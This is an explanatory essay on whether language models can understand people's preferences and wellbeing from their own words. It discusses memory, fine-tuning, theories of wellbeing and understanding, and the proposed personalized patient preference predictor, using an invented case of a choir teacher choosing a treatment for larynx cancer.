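# Whether language models can understand people's preferences and wellbeing from what they say about themselves

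## What it means to understand a person from their own words

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it is given. People ask models such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice on work, money, illness and family, and reveal a good deal about themselves in doing so. A model can use what they reveal to answer questions about them, such as which of two jobs a user would prefer, whether a patient would agree to an operation, or whether moving abroad would be good for someone. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree on whether a model that answers such questions accurately understands the person.

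Some hold that to understand a person, it is enough to make reliable predictions from their own words. Others hold that nobody can understand fear or pain without having felt something, and a language model is usually assumed to feel nothing. Still others hold that two parties have to reach understanding together, in conversation, with the person free to correct the other's interpretation of them.

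In an invented case, a retired choir teacher who has said "I could not live without my voice" must choose between two treatments for cancer of the larynx, or voice box. Surgeons can remove the larynx, and her natural voice with it. Many patients learn to speak again after this operation, for instance through a small valve between the windpipe and the gullet, but they sound different, and she could no longer sing as she used to. Radiation with chemotherapy would probably leave her a voice, but 45 in 100 patients like her are alive five years later, compared with 60 in 100 after surgery (these figures are also invented).

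### How a model comes to have information about her

The simplest route is the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The model breaks this text into short pieces and calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given everything so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the prompt contains the teacher's sentence, advice that treats her voice as precious becomes more probable. The model itself has not changed, and a new conversation starts without the sentence. According to OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

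Stored memory carries text from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT at first kept a list of notes, which it wrote only during a conversation and usually on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI acknowledges that these notes tended to become outdated. In April 2025, the company added a process that compiles memories in the background from the user's chat history, without the user having to ask. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user's past mention of liking Thai food may affect a later suggestion for lunch.

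When the user comes back, the software can put the memories into the prompt, ahead of the new question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how people want models to use memory, includes two prompts of this kind. One lists memories and tells the model not to force unrelated ones into the answer. The other tells the model to always look for ways to connect the question to the user's background. Instructions like these, which the teacher never sees, partly determine how often her remark about her voice comes up in later answers.

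Connected records give the model material that the person did not write for it. OpenAI lists files and connected apps among the places where ChatGPT's information about a user may be found. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a suggestion that software should analyse patients' electronic health records and social media to estimate whether they would consent to a treatment. Such records are often too long for a prompt, so a search program first picks out the passages that look relevant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result can be no better than the search. For example, the teacher may once have written to a friend about a colleague who lived contentedly after the same operation, but the model will answer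 without that letter if the search misses it.

Fine-tuning instead continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, here the teacher's letters and past decisions. This alters the numbers inside the model that determine which continuations are probable, so its output reflects her habits of speech and judgment even when the prompt contains nothing about her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training changes behaviour more deeply than prompting does, because a prompt has limited room, so a long history has to be summarised and loses detail, and because a prompt affects the surface features of an answer more easily than the reasoning behind it. But fine-tuning needs a lot of text, and few people have left enough on the relevant subject. A model trained on too little tends to overfit, reproducing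 accidents of the sample instead of the person's general tendencies.

Each of these routes can change the teacher's sentence. A background process might turn "I could not live without my voice" into a note that the user values her voice highly. The note is true, but it leaves out what a doctor would most want to know, which is whether she meant "I could not live" literally.

### Preferences, values, interests and wellbeing

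A self-report is anything people say or write about themselves, from a survey answer to a long interview. The teacher's sentence is a self-report that could express several different things.

A preference ranks one option above another, such as comfort over longer survival, or radiation over surgery. A value is something a person considers important, such as making music with other people, and it gives reasons for many preferences. A person's interests are the subjects and activities that hold their attention, such as choral music. An operation can also be "in a person's interest" even if it does not interest them, but the clearer term for this second sense is wellbeing, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for a person from what is morally good. A gift to charity may be morally good, but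 that does not settle whether giving it was good for the donor.

These can differ, though they are easy to confuse. The teacher may value her voice above almost everything and still prefer the surgery because she also wants to see her grandchildren grow up. Or she may prefer the radiation and be worse off for it. A model that infers her preference from her stated value and then recommends the preferred treatment as good for her has made two inferences, and either can be wrong.

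### How far people can report their own wellbeing

How much a person's words reveal about their wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Because pleasure and pain are "inside people's heads", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and hard to measure, self-report is close to indispensable. If the teacher says that singing makes her happy, hardly anyone could have better evidence than she does. Her remark about living without a voice is weaker evidence, because it is a forecast of how she would feel in a condition she has never been in, and people can misjudge their future feelings.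 John Stuart Mill, who thought some pleasures better in kind than others, left the comparison to "competent judges" who had experienced both. If we extend his test to her case, the teacher is not a competent judge of life with a voice against life without one, though a singer who has had the operation might be.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience, such as a lifetime of singing in great choirs, without the user noticing that it wasn't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Desire theories account for this by holding that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists came to the same idea for the more practical reason that people's choices reveal their preferences but not their pleasures.

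On the simplest desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their present desires are satisfied, so a sincere self-report is nearly enough to tell us what is good for them. But present desires can be terrible guides to wellbeing. An adolescent, furious that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger, yet nobody thinks his life would go better if he did. Desire theorists can respond by counting desires over a whole life and giving priority to those about its overall shape. This doesn't resolve the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since earliest childhood and chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. The teacher is in a similar position regarding life after the operation. On an informed desire theory, what is good for her therefore depends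 on what she would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts, including how people sound when they speak through a valve. What she says now is only evidence of what she would want then, which she has not told us and may never have considered.

A model might help here by supplying the facts the teacher lacks and working out what she would want if she knew them. But according to the encyclopedia's entry, a strict desire theory holds that people benefit only from getting what they actually want. Suppose a model correctly calculates that the teacher would want the surgery if she were fully informed, but she does not want it now. Anyone who claims that the surgery would still benefit her, simply because she would want it if informed, has abandoned the desire theory for an objective list theory and is using her hypothetical desires only as evidence of what is good for her.

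Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons that go beyond pleasure and desire. On this view, the teacher can report what her life contains, such as her friends in the choir and the former pupils who still write to her, but she can be wrong about what those things contribute to her wellbeing. Critics find the theory elitist, because it allows that something could be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. A hybrid theory partly answers this objection by holding that the goods on the list benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire, which restores some authority to her testimony. Another reply is to put autonomy on the list, so that living by one's own informed reflection is itself a good. If that is right, part of what is good for the teacher is making this choice herself, and even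 an accurate guess by a relative or a machine could not provide that.

The theories also don't determine who should decide. A doctor can believe that the surgery would be better for the patient and that nobody has the right to force her to have it.

### Prediction, reasons and the view from inside

"Understanding" is no tidier a notion than wellbeing, and people use the word for at least three different achievements.

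In the least demanding sense, someone understands the teacher if they can predict what she will choose. A model would need to give a probability, perhaps 70% that she chooses the surgery, and have a record showing that, across many patients, outcomes it gave a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. Such a forecast may have little to do with her. If most patients her age choose surgery, a model that ignored everything she said would still predict surgery and usually be right.

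Understanding her reasons means knowing why she made the remark about her voice. If she was thinking of singing, radiation may offer less than it seems, because it can damage a singing voice too. If she was thinking of her husband, who has lost his sight and to whom she reads every evening, speech through a valve might be enough. Or she may have been exaggerating, as people do when they say they could not live without coffee. The differences between these readings matter most when the facts change. Suppose a doctor mentions the valve for the first time, or the gap in survival turns out to be 40 in 100 rather than 15. Someone who knows her reasons can work out what she would now think, which they could not do if they knew only that she leans towards radiation. They can also notice when fear or family pressure is pushing her towards a choice that conflicts with what she cares about.

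In several of the sixteen publications on AI prediction in medicine that Refolo and colleagues reviewed, critics object that machines cannot engage with the reasons and values behind a patient's preferences, and that respecting autonomy takes more than an accurate forecast. A sceptic will answer that working out what a patient would think if the facts were different is just more prediction, over a wider range of questions. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding a patient requires anything more once a model can make those predictions reliably.

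Another kind of understanding is knowing what the teacher's situation feels like, such as hearing her note settle into a choir's chord or lying awake with a tumour in her throat. This seems to require having feelings and sensations, and enough of them to imagine hers. People can also fall short of this. Her surgeon may never have sung, and her daughter has never had cancer. Even the teacher, who knows what it is like to have a voice and fear losing it, does not know what it is like to live without one. A former patient does know, but may still guess wrongly what the teacher will choose, having never met her.

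### Why the question is practical now

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to OpenAI, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

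OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), describes two ways a model can fail a user. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise what the user might have overlooked, and never to treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. The Spec's guidance on memory, according to the German trade report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), is that a model should keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, and should not turn a request made in one context into a standing preference. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around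 Five Core Values* (2026) notes, so these remain aims.

The guidance is sensible enough in the teacher's case because she is there to answer questions. If she asks for help with a letter declining the surgery, the model can ask whether anyone has told her about the valve, and then write the letter she wants.

Suppose instead that she has a stroke before choosing and can no longer decide. Her daughter may then become her surrogate, the person who decides for her. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the daughter should choose what her mother would have chosen. Under the best interests standard, she should choose whatever best promotes her mother's wellbeing, which again raises the dispute between theories of wellbeing. Refolo and colleagues observe that preferences matter under either standard, but they are often hard to establish. Most people leave no advance directive (a prior statement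 of the treatment they would want), the directives that exist often don't fit the circumstances, and surrogates often misjudge what the patient wanted. Because substituted judgment, read literally, requires only the choice the patient would have made, it is the natural standard for which to propose a predictive machine. The most ambitious proposal so far is the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model adapted to one patient's own words and records.

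## The case that good prediction from a person's own words is enough

A choir teacher's daughter can't observe her mother's thoughts directly. She has learned from forty years of remarks, letters and decisions that her mother exaggerates about coffee but seldom about music. Her mother's surgeon has only a few appointments and a file. If either of them understands the teacher, that understanding came from her words and behaviour, and a model with the same material starts with the same evidence.

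This is the main argument for a functional view of understanding, which defines understanding by what it enables someone to do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding as, roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. On the functional view, anyone who can predict and explain the teacher's choices, including in situations she has never discussed, understands her in the sense that matters for helping her, whether or not they also feel anything.

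### Judging understanding by what it can do

The view is older than language models. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023), a paper on whether models grasp indirect answers, traces it to Alan Turing. Under Turing's test, a system understands if nobody could tell its replies from a normal person's. John Searle disagreed. He imagined someone in a closed room who answers messages in a language they do not know by following written instructions. With good enough instructions, the replies would match a native speaker's, but Searle holds that the person would still understand nothing, because understanding is more than a disposition to reply correctly.

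The boldest recent defence is *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025). It starts from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Cappelen and Dever argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, and that whatever knows things has beliefs. Some critics accept that a model answered the question but deny that it knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we also judge what people know by their answers. Teachers set tests, and we take more questions to a friend who could name the director of a French film. Anyone who accepts this inference for people but rejects it for machines needs to explain the difference.

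Cappelen and Dever insist that they are not functionalists, because they treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife rightly concludes that Jones is the murderer, although Jones could be innocent. Searle's room likewise shows only that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew. A sceptic would have to name a feature that people have and models lack, and show that understanding depends on it. Conscious experience is the obvious candidate, but Cappelen and Dever decline to discuss it. They are less convincing when they claim that people tell minds from mindless things with well over 99% reliability, because people earned that record with other people, dogs and refrigerators, not with machines trained on human writing until they sounded human.

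Other philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a thing has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, which is true of people and not of apples. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), apply this view to cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something. They argue that ascribing beliefs and intentions explains such cases more easily than the details of the program do, so anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should become more confident that models have these states. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more guarded and speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if people can interpret its behaviour as if it believed something, whether or not it really does. But even very simple systems can have quasi-states. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*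 (2025) points out that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s with canned replies, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing.

So the functional view needs a test that ELIZA would fail, and the usual proposal is to ask about changed circumstances. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks, the hardest of which is answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies the idea to machines. For example, a person who understands a microwave oven can say what would happen with a different food or a modified design. For the choir teacher, an equivalent question is what she would choose if her husband had not lost his sight.

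It is harder to decide how well a system must do to count as understanding a person than to count as understanding a microwave. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) says that a model functionally understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert, but it isn't obvious who the expert on the teacher is. Her daughter knows her best but may guess wrong, and even the teacher may be wrong about her life after the operation.

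*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adds a condition on the system's internal workings. A system understands a property of its target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to the target by stable principles, and allows reliable predictions. Freeborn takes the notion of a real pattern from Daniel Dennett. A pattern in data is real if a finite description captures the data more briefly than a list would and predicts them much better than chance. Suppose the teacher has, over the years, given up several comforts without complaint but never broken a promise to a particular person. That description is shorter than a list of her decisions and helps predict the next one. A system that only stored the list would not understand her at all, and most systems fall somewhere in between. Freeborn's own examples come from subjects such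 as geometry and games. He leaves language models for later, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether this gives them an understanding of anything beyond it.

A theory of what preferences are also supports the functional view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out Robert Stalnaker's view that a person desires something if they are inclined to do whatever would probably achieve it if their beliefs were correct. The paper uses this view to ask whether AI agents have desires, but it applies just as well to patients. If the teacher's preference for surgery consists in how she would act across a range of circumstances, then someone who can predict her actions across that range has missed nothing about the preference. This holds only on the "narrow" version of the theory. A "wide" version counts dispositions to feel as well as to act, so a predictor would also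 have to get her dread of the operation right.

Queloz and Beckmann argue in *Why We Care about Understanding* that because robust competence is hard to observe directly, people developed the concept of understanding as an efficient way to identify whom to trust and learn from. If they are right, a family that asks whether a model understands the teacher mainly wants to know whether to rely on it in situations she left no instructions for.

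None of these philosophers is writing about patients, and understanding the sentence "I could not live without my voice" is a much smaller achievement than understanding the woman who wrote it. The P4 is relevant to the step from understanding the sentence to understanding the person, although its designers do not describe it as a test of any theory of understanding.

### Predicting a patient from people like her

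The P4 grew out of an earlier proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe that proposal and try to improve on it in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Rid and Wendler wanted to ask a large random sample of the public which treatments they would want in various hypothetical medical situations, and to record their age, gender, insurance status and other characteristics. Statisticians would work out how the answers vary with these characteristics. When a patient could no longer decide, staff would enter her characteristics and learn what people like her mostly want. Her relatives and doctors would use the result as one piece of evidence.

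Earp and colleagues illustrate this with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor might predict that most young women of her background would not want the feeding to continue.

Critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that this is a fact about other women. On a strong version of their view, a decision made for S should be based only on the reasons, values and evidence that she considered, or would have. S might refuse tube feeding because she dreads dependence or because of something she saw happen to a relative, but her age, 26, would hardly be a reason. Even if the prediction is correct, it is not based on anything she cared about.

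Rid and Wendler's predictor also has weaknesses that matter to someone who cares only about correct predictions and not about respect. The functional view requires predictions across new situations, but the predictor is most reliable for situations that the survey covered. It can also be right about S only to the extent that she resembles her group. If her mother tells the doctors that S once changed her mind about tube feeding after visiting a friend in hospital, the predictor cannot use this information.

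### From the patient's letters to a prediction

Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient herself to create what they call a digital psychological twin. Her family and doctors could question it when a decision is needed.

The simplest data to collect are the patient's existing writing, such as emails and blog posts, past treatment decisions in her health records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she is still well, she could also answer questions about treatments she might one day face, perhaps during a regular check-up. Or she could make a series of forced choices on her phone, such as between living five years with her natural voice and eight without it, which might reveal values she could not have put into words. If she has already lost the capacity to decide, her relatives could answer questions about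 what she would want.

Earp and colleagues would train only the last few layers of the model on the patient's text, so that the model keeps its general command of language. Developers can give some sources more weight by training on them for more epochs, or passes through the material. They might go through her answers to medical questions many times and her shopping history only once or twice. They could also start from a base model trained on population surveys or health records, which would combine the new proposal with the old one. Even without that step, a P4 would still draw a good deal on other people's words, because its base model learned from the writing of millions of people.

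To query the finished model, a doctor or relative describes the medical situation and asks what the patient would want. Sharadin points out that the politeness or word choice of the question can change the model's answer, even though neither gives any information about the patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), suggest techniques such as prompt ensembling, which combines the answers to several versions of a question. They would also consider letting users choose only from questions that developers have already tested.

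The P4 would estimate three things: which treatment the patient would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, whether her daughter should have the last word even against the prediction), and how certain she is about these preferences and how strongly she holds them. Earp and colleagues also want the system to report how uncertain its own predictions are, because language models can state a poor inference as confidently as a good one. The relatives and doctors would still make the decision, weighing the output with everything else they know.

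In 2024, the evidence that the P4 could work was indirect. A model fine-tuned on the publications of three of its designers had picked up their style and ways of arguing, and another, trained on Dennett's writings, had answered new questions much as he did. Other models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. Two years later they were still working on a prototype, but Georg Starke and colleagues had tested a similar predictor that uses other machine-learning methods.

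### What the designers claim

Earp and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a P4 would probably be more accurate than the population-based predictor, and that its predictions would "more directly reflect each patient's own reasons and values". The second claim is about the source of the predictions. If S wrote to a friend that she would want every chance, however small, a prediction that she would accept tube feeding can reflect her reasons in the way a good summary of her letters would. This does not show that the model understands those reasons, and Earp and colleagues do not claim that it does.

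They argue instead that nobody should demand that a machine appreciate a patient's reasons. Suppose a surrogate correctly reports, from a recent conversation, what a patient would want, but has no idea why. Few people would say the surrogate had failed to respect her. Demanding more of a machine would hold it to a higher standard than her relatives, and many patients cannot explain their own preferences.

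In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues still doubt that a P4 needs to understand a patient's reasoning, in any sense, to improve on current practice. If a patient wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. Whether a P4 could understand the patient's reasoning depends, they write, on what "understand" means. If it requires a subjective experience of grasping how things fit together, a P4 probably could not, because most people think that language models lack consciousness. They add that a P4 can still produce candidate reasons for people to evaluate. For a patient named John, it might cite an email of June 6, 1990, in which he wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

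The examples of the surrogate and of Grandpa are less helpful than they seem, because in both the patient has already stated a preference that fits the case, and families would turn to a P4 mostly when no such statement exists. If Grandpa's chance of recovery is 30%, or if he would recover his memory but not his feelings for his family, somebody has to extend what he said to a case he did not mention. That is hard to do well without some idea of what he was trying to avoid. John's email is more useful, since his family can check that he wrote it and judge whether it applies. But they cannot tell from the citation alone whether the email influenced the prediction or the model found it afterwards.

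A patient's reasons matter more in another part of the 2026 paper, which takes up Ben Schwan's question of whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that fits her values. If a patient always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not want the P4 to refuse the drugs on her behalf now that she is unconscious. This is humane but harder to do, because the record shows only that she refused. To override this refusal but respect a considered refusal of chemotherapy, the system must distinguish fears from commitments, which is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding someone's reasons. A functionalist can accept this and say that the P4 would have to predict more than choices. But this requirement fits poorly with the view of the P4 as a narrow tool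 that doesn't need understanding.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Even if all of this is right, a model may give correct answers for reasons unconnected with the patient. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) connects this worry to an old distinction between performance (how well a system does on a task) and competence (the underlying ability the task is meant to measure). A model can perform well because the test questions were in its training data, or because a superficial feature happens to go with the right answers.

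The superficial feature a P4 is most likely to rely on is what most people want. Starke and Ralf Jox warned that even a fine-tuned model might default to the view most common in its original training data. If 80 of 100 patients would refuse long-term ventilation (an invented figure), a P4 that ignored their letters and predicted refusal for everyone would be right 80 times. The 20 patients it got wrong would be the ones for whom a personalised model was worth building. Such a P4 would do the same job as Rid and Wendler's predictor, but without the careful survey. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how many layers to retrain and for how many epochs, and they quote another commentator's answer, "let's build them and find out". That is reasonable if the developers run tests that could reveal the problem, since an overall accuracy score could easily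 hide it.

A better test would score the unusual patients separately and also give the model another patient's letters under the teacher's name. If the two women want different things but the prediction stays the same, the teacher's letters did not affect it.

Changing the circumstances reveals more, because a model that has picked up her reasons should respond to some changes and ignore others. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the teacher would choose radiation. It may have tracked her actual concern, or it may have learned only that people who call something precious choose the treatment that preserves it. If we add that radiation would probably ruin her singing voice, and singing was her concern, the prediction should move towards surgery. If she was thinking of reading to her blind husband, that detail should hardly matter, but the prediction should move if we add that patients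 with a valve can read aloud for an hour. Renaming the hospital should change nothing. A model that relies on the word "precious" will fail some of these tests, even if its original prediction was right. Linguists test models in much the same way, with pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned grammar predicts "are", while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun predicts "is".

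Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner describe a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal states contained a map of the board, and when researchers altered one square on the map, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used the map. Later work suggested that the model computes the map with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Freeborn expects something close to this of such systems in general and calls it fractured understanding, meaning competence made up of fragments that each work locally but are not unified by a few general principles. A P4 with a fractured understanding of the teacher might be right about her larynx but wrong about whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia, and give no warning that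 it had moved from one fragment to another.

Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks understanding. Millière and Buckner note that a system can have an ability and still fail for unrelated reasons, such as unfamiliar wording in the question. Similarly, a daughter who understands her mother very well may answer questions about her badly at three in the morning in a hospital corridor.

Functionalists can accept most of this objection, because they already required success on new cases as well as familiar ones. But it does force them to decide whether behaviour alone is enough. Ned Block imagined a machine, later called Blockhead, that converses by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations. A Blockhead for the teacher would contain her choice in every possible situation, so it would pass every test of predicting her choices. Anyone who judges by behaviour alone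 has to say that it understands her, while Freeborn can deny it, because the table compresses nothing. Real language models are not Blockheads, since they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data.

A more practical difficulty is that a new case can test a P4 only if somebody knows the right answer, and after the teacher's stroke nobody does. Earp and colleagues would therefore test a P4 on people who can still answer, by comparing its predictions with their choices in hypothetical scenarios, and where possible on patients close to losing capacity. Such tests measure stated choices. If a P4 is supposed to follow deeper values instead, a mismatch could mean that the model failed, or that it was right about the person's values and the person chose out of, say, a fear of needles. The score alone can't distinguish the two. Whatever the tests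 show, the teacher's family would be trusting the P4 because of its record with other patients, so their reason to believe a prediction made from her own words would be facts about other people.

The teacher could have supplied some of that evidence herself. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive while that person can still approve or edit it. They want to get more directives written, but each line the teacher crossed out would also have shown where the model was wrong about her.

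## The case that understanding requires having felt something

Suppose the choir teacher wrote to a friend that she dreads waking after the operation, opening her mouth and hearing nothing. A model can relate this sentence to thousands of others about dread. On the functional view, that amounts to understanding if the model's predictions about her turn out right. Many people find this hard to accept, because they think that anyone who has never dreaded anything must be missing what she is saying. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

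1. What matters to people is partly how things feel to them.
2. Knowing how something feels requires having felt something relevantly like it.
3. Language models have never felt anything.
4. So language models miss part of what people tell them about what matters to them.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Hedonists think that only feelings ultimately matter, and even Nozick meant his experience machine to show only that other things matter too. But feelings matter more to some choices than to others. If the teacher writes that her piano should go to her old school, she is hardly describing a feeling. So the argument, if it works, applies better to her remark about dread than to her remark about the piano.

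### Bats, colours and first children

The best-known support for premise 2 comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. He holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sonar, which works like no human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells them only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel argues that our imagination draws on our own experience and is therefore limited by it. The same difficulty arises between people. He does not think he can grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, or that this person could grasp his. One person can correctly say how another feels, but only if they are similar enough to take up the other's point of view.

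Nagel treats this similarity as a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might have a rough idea of what a bat's sonar is like. Premise 2 therefore requires only having felt something "relevantly like" the feeling in question. For example, the teacher's surgeon has never had cancer but has presumably been frightened and had a sore throat.

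Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical information there is about colour vision. When she first sees colours, it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson concludes that physical information leaves out how experiences feel, including "the hurtfulness of pains". A language model likewise has a lot of information about experiences it has not had. It is worse off than Mary in one way, since she has at least seen grey and has probably had feelings such as boredom.

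Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the same idea to decisions. On the standard theory, a rational person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest expected value. People deciding whether to have a child often try to do this by asking what it would be like for them. Paul argues that they cannot, because having a first child is "epistemically transformative", meaning that only the experience can teach them what it is like. It can also change what they care about most. Talking to parents doesn't solve the problem, and Paul doubts that even a person's perfect duplicate who had a child first could tell them enough. She quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite and thought that no lesson, however thorough, could teach him what it was like.

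Losing one's larynx is plausibly transformative in both ways. But this makes Paul's argument awkward to use against machines in particular, because if Paul is right, the teacher can't say how good or bad life without a larynx would be for her, and neither can her daughter, her surgeon or the model.

Predicting the teacher's choice doesn't require this knowledge, because she will choose based on what she expects that life to be like. What it would actually be like matters only for judging which treatment would be good for her.

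### What Mary could already predict

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows before she leaves the room exactly how light from the sky affects the eye and brain and leads a person to say "The sky is blue". She could therefore predict the sentence without ever having seen blue. Jackson also imagines Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. He writes that even if we knew everything about Fred's behaviour and dispositions, we still wouldn't know what his extra colour looks like. At the time, Jackson believed that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. Nagel writes that one could ascribe a person's functional states to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing.

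Both arguments are compatible with a machine that feels nothing and never makes a wrong prediction about anyone. Real models make wrong predictions because they have only some text about a person, not all the physical facts, but a human reader of the same text would lack those facts too.

The conclusion that models "miss part of what people tell them" could mean that a model doesn't know what the teacher's dread feels like, or that it misreads her and so reaches wrong conclusions about what she wants or what would be good for her. To get from the first claim to the second, the argument needs the premise that people use their knowledge of how things feel to work out what others want, and that nothing else works as well. That premise is a claim about psychology, and thought experiments about bats or colours can't establish it.

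Some philosophers also deny that Mary learns a fact. Lewis thinks she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it when she sees it. Jackson himself, in his later *Postscript on Qualia*, no longer saw a reason to think she learns anything new about how things are. Paul says it doesn't matter to her argument whether Mary lacks a fact or an ability, but it matters a lot here. If there are facts about the teacher's dread that only someone who has felt dread can know, a model cannot learn them however many letters it reads. If the model only lacks the ability to imagine dread, it lacks one way of working out what she wants, and there may be others. For example, a musicologist deaf from birth cannot hear a chord in her head, but she can tell from the score which note makes it clash.

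### Learning how something feels from other people

People keep consulting testimony despite what Lewis and Paul say about it. Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, points out that readers buy books such as Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn what many philosophers say no book can teach. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, sets out to explain the pessimists' side, on which reading someone's birth story arguably cannot tell you what it is like to give birth. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, traces the disagreement to two plausible ideas. One is that knowing what an experience is like requires having had it. The other is that it requires knowing an answer to "What is it like?", and an answer sounds like something one person could give another. If a former patient writes that strangers on the telephone now take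 her for a man, and that this hurt for a year and then stopped, the teacher has learned a good part of an answer, and a model can get the same part from the same sentence.

Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, argues that imagination "comes in a close second" to experience as a teacher. She says skilled imaginers can sometimes use a technique she calls scaffolding to imagine experiences radically different from any they have had. Her argument applies more clearly to the surgeon than to a model, because scaffolding presumably has to start from something the imaginer has felt.

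The most useful reply to Paul here comes from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They accept that we can't know in advance what a really new experience is like, but deny that this stops us from estimating how good or bad it would be. They have never been tortured and are quite sure they would hate it. They also imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet that offers an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but these reports give her excellent reason to go in. Sharadin (2015), who later criticised the P4, similarly replies to Paul that reasonable expectations about an unfamiliar outcome are enough for a rational choice.

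Dougherty and colleagues list three sources of evidence about the value of an experience one hasn't had: what other people say about it, how they behave, and its resemblance to experiences one has had. A model that feels nothing lacks only the third. It has more testimony than any doctor could read in a lifetime, and evidence of people's behaviour, at least where somebody wrote it down.

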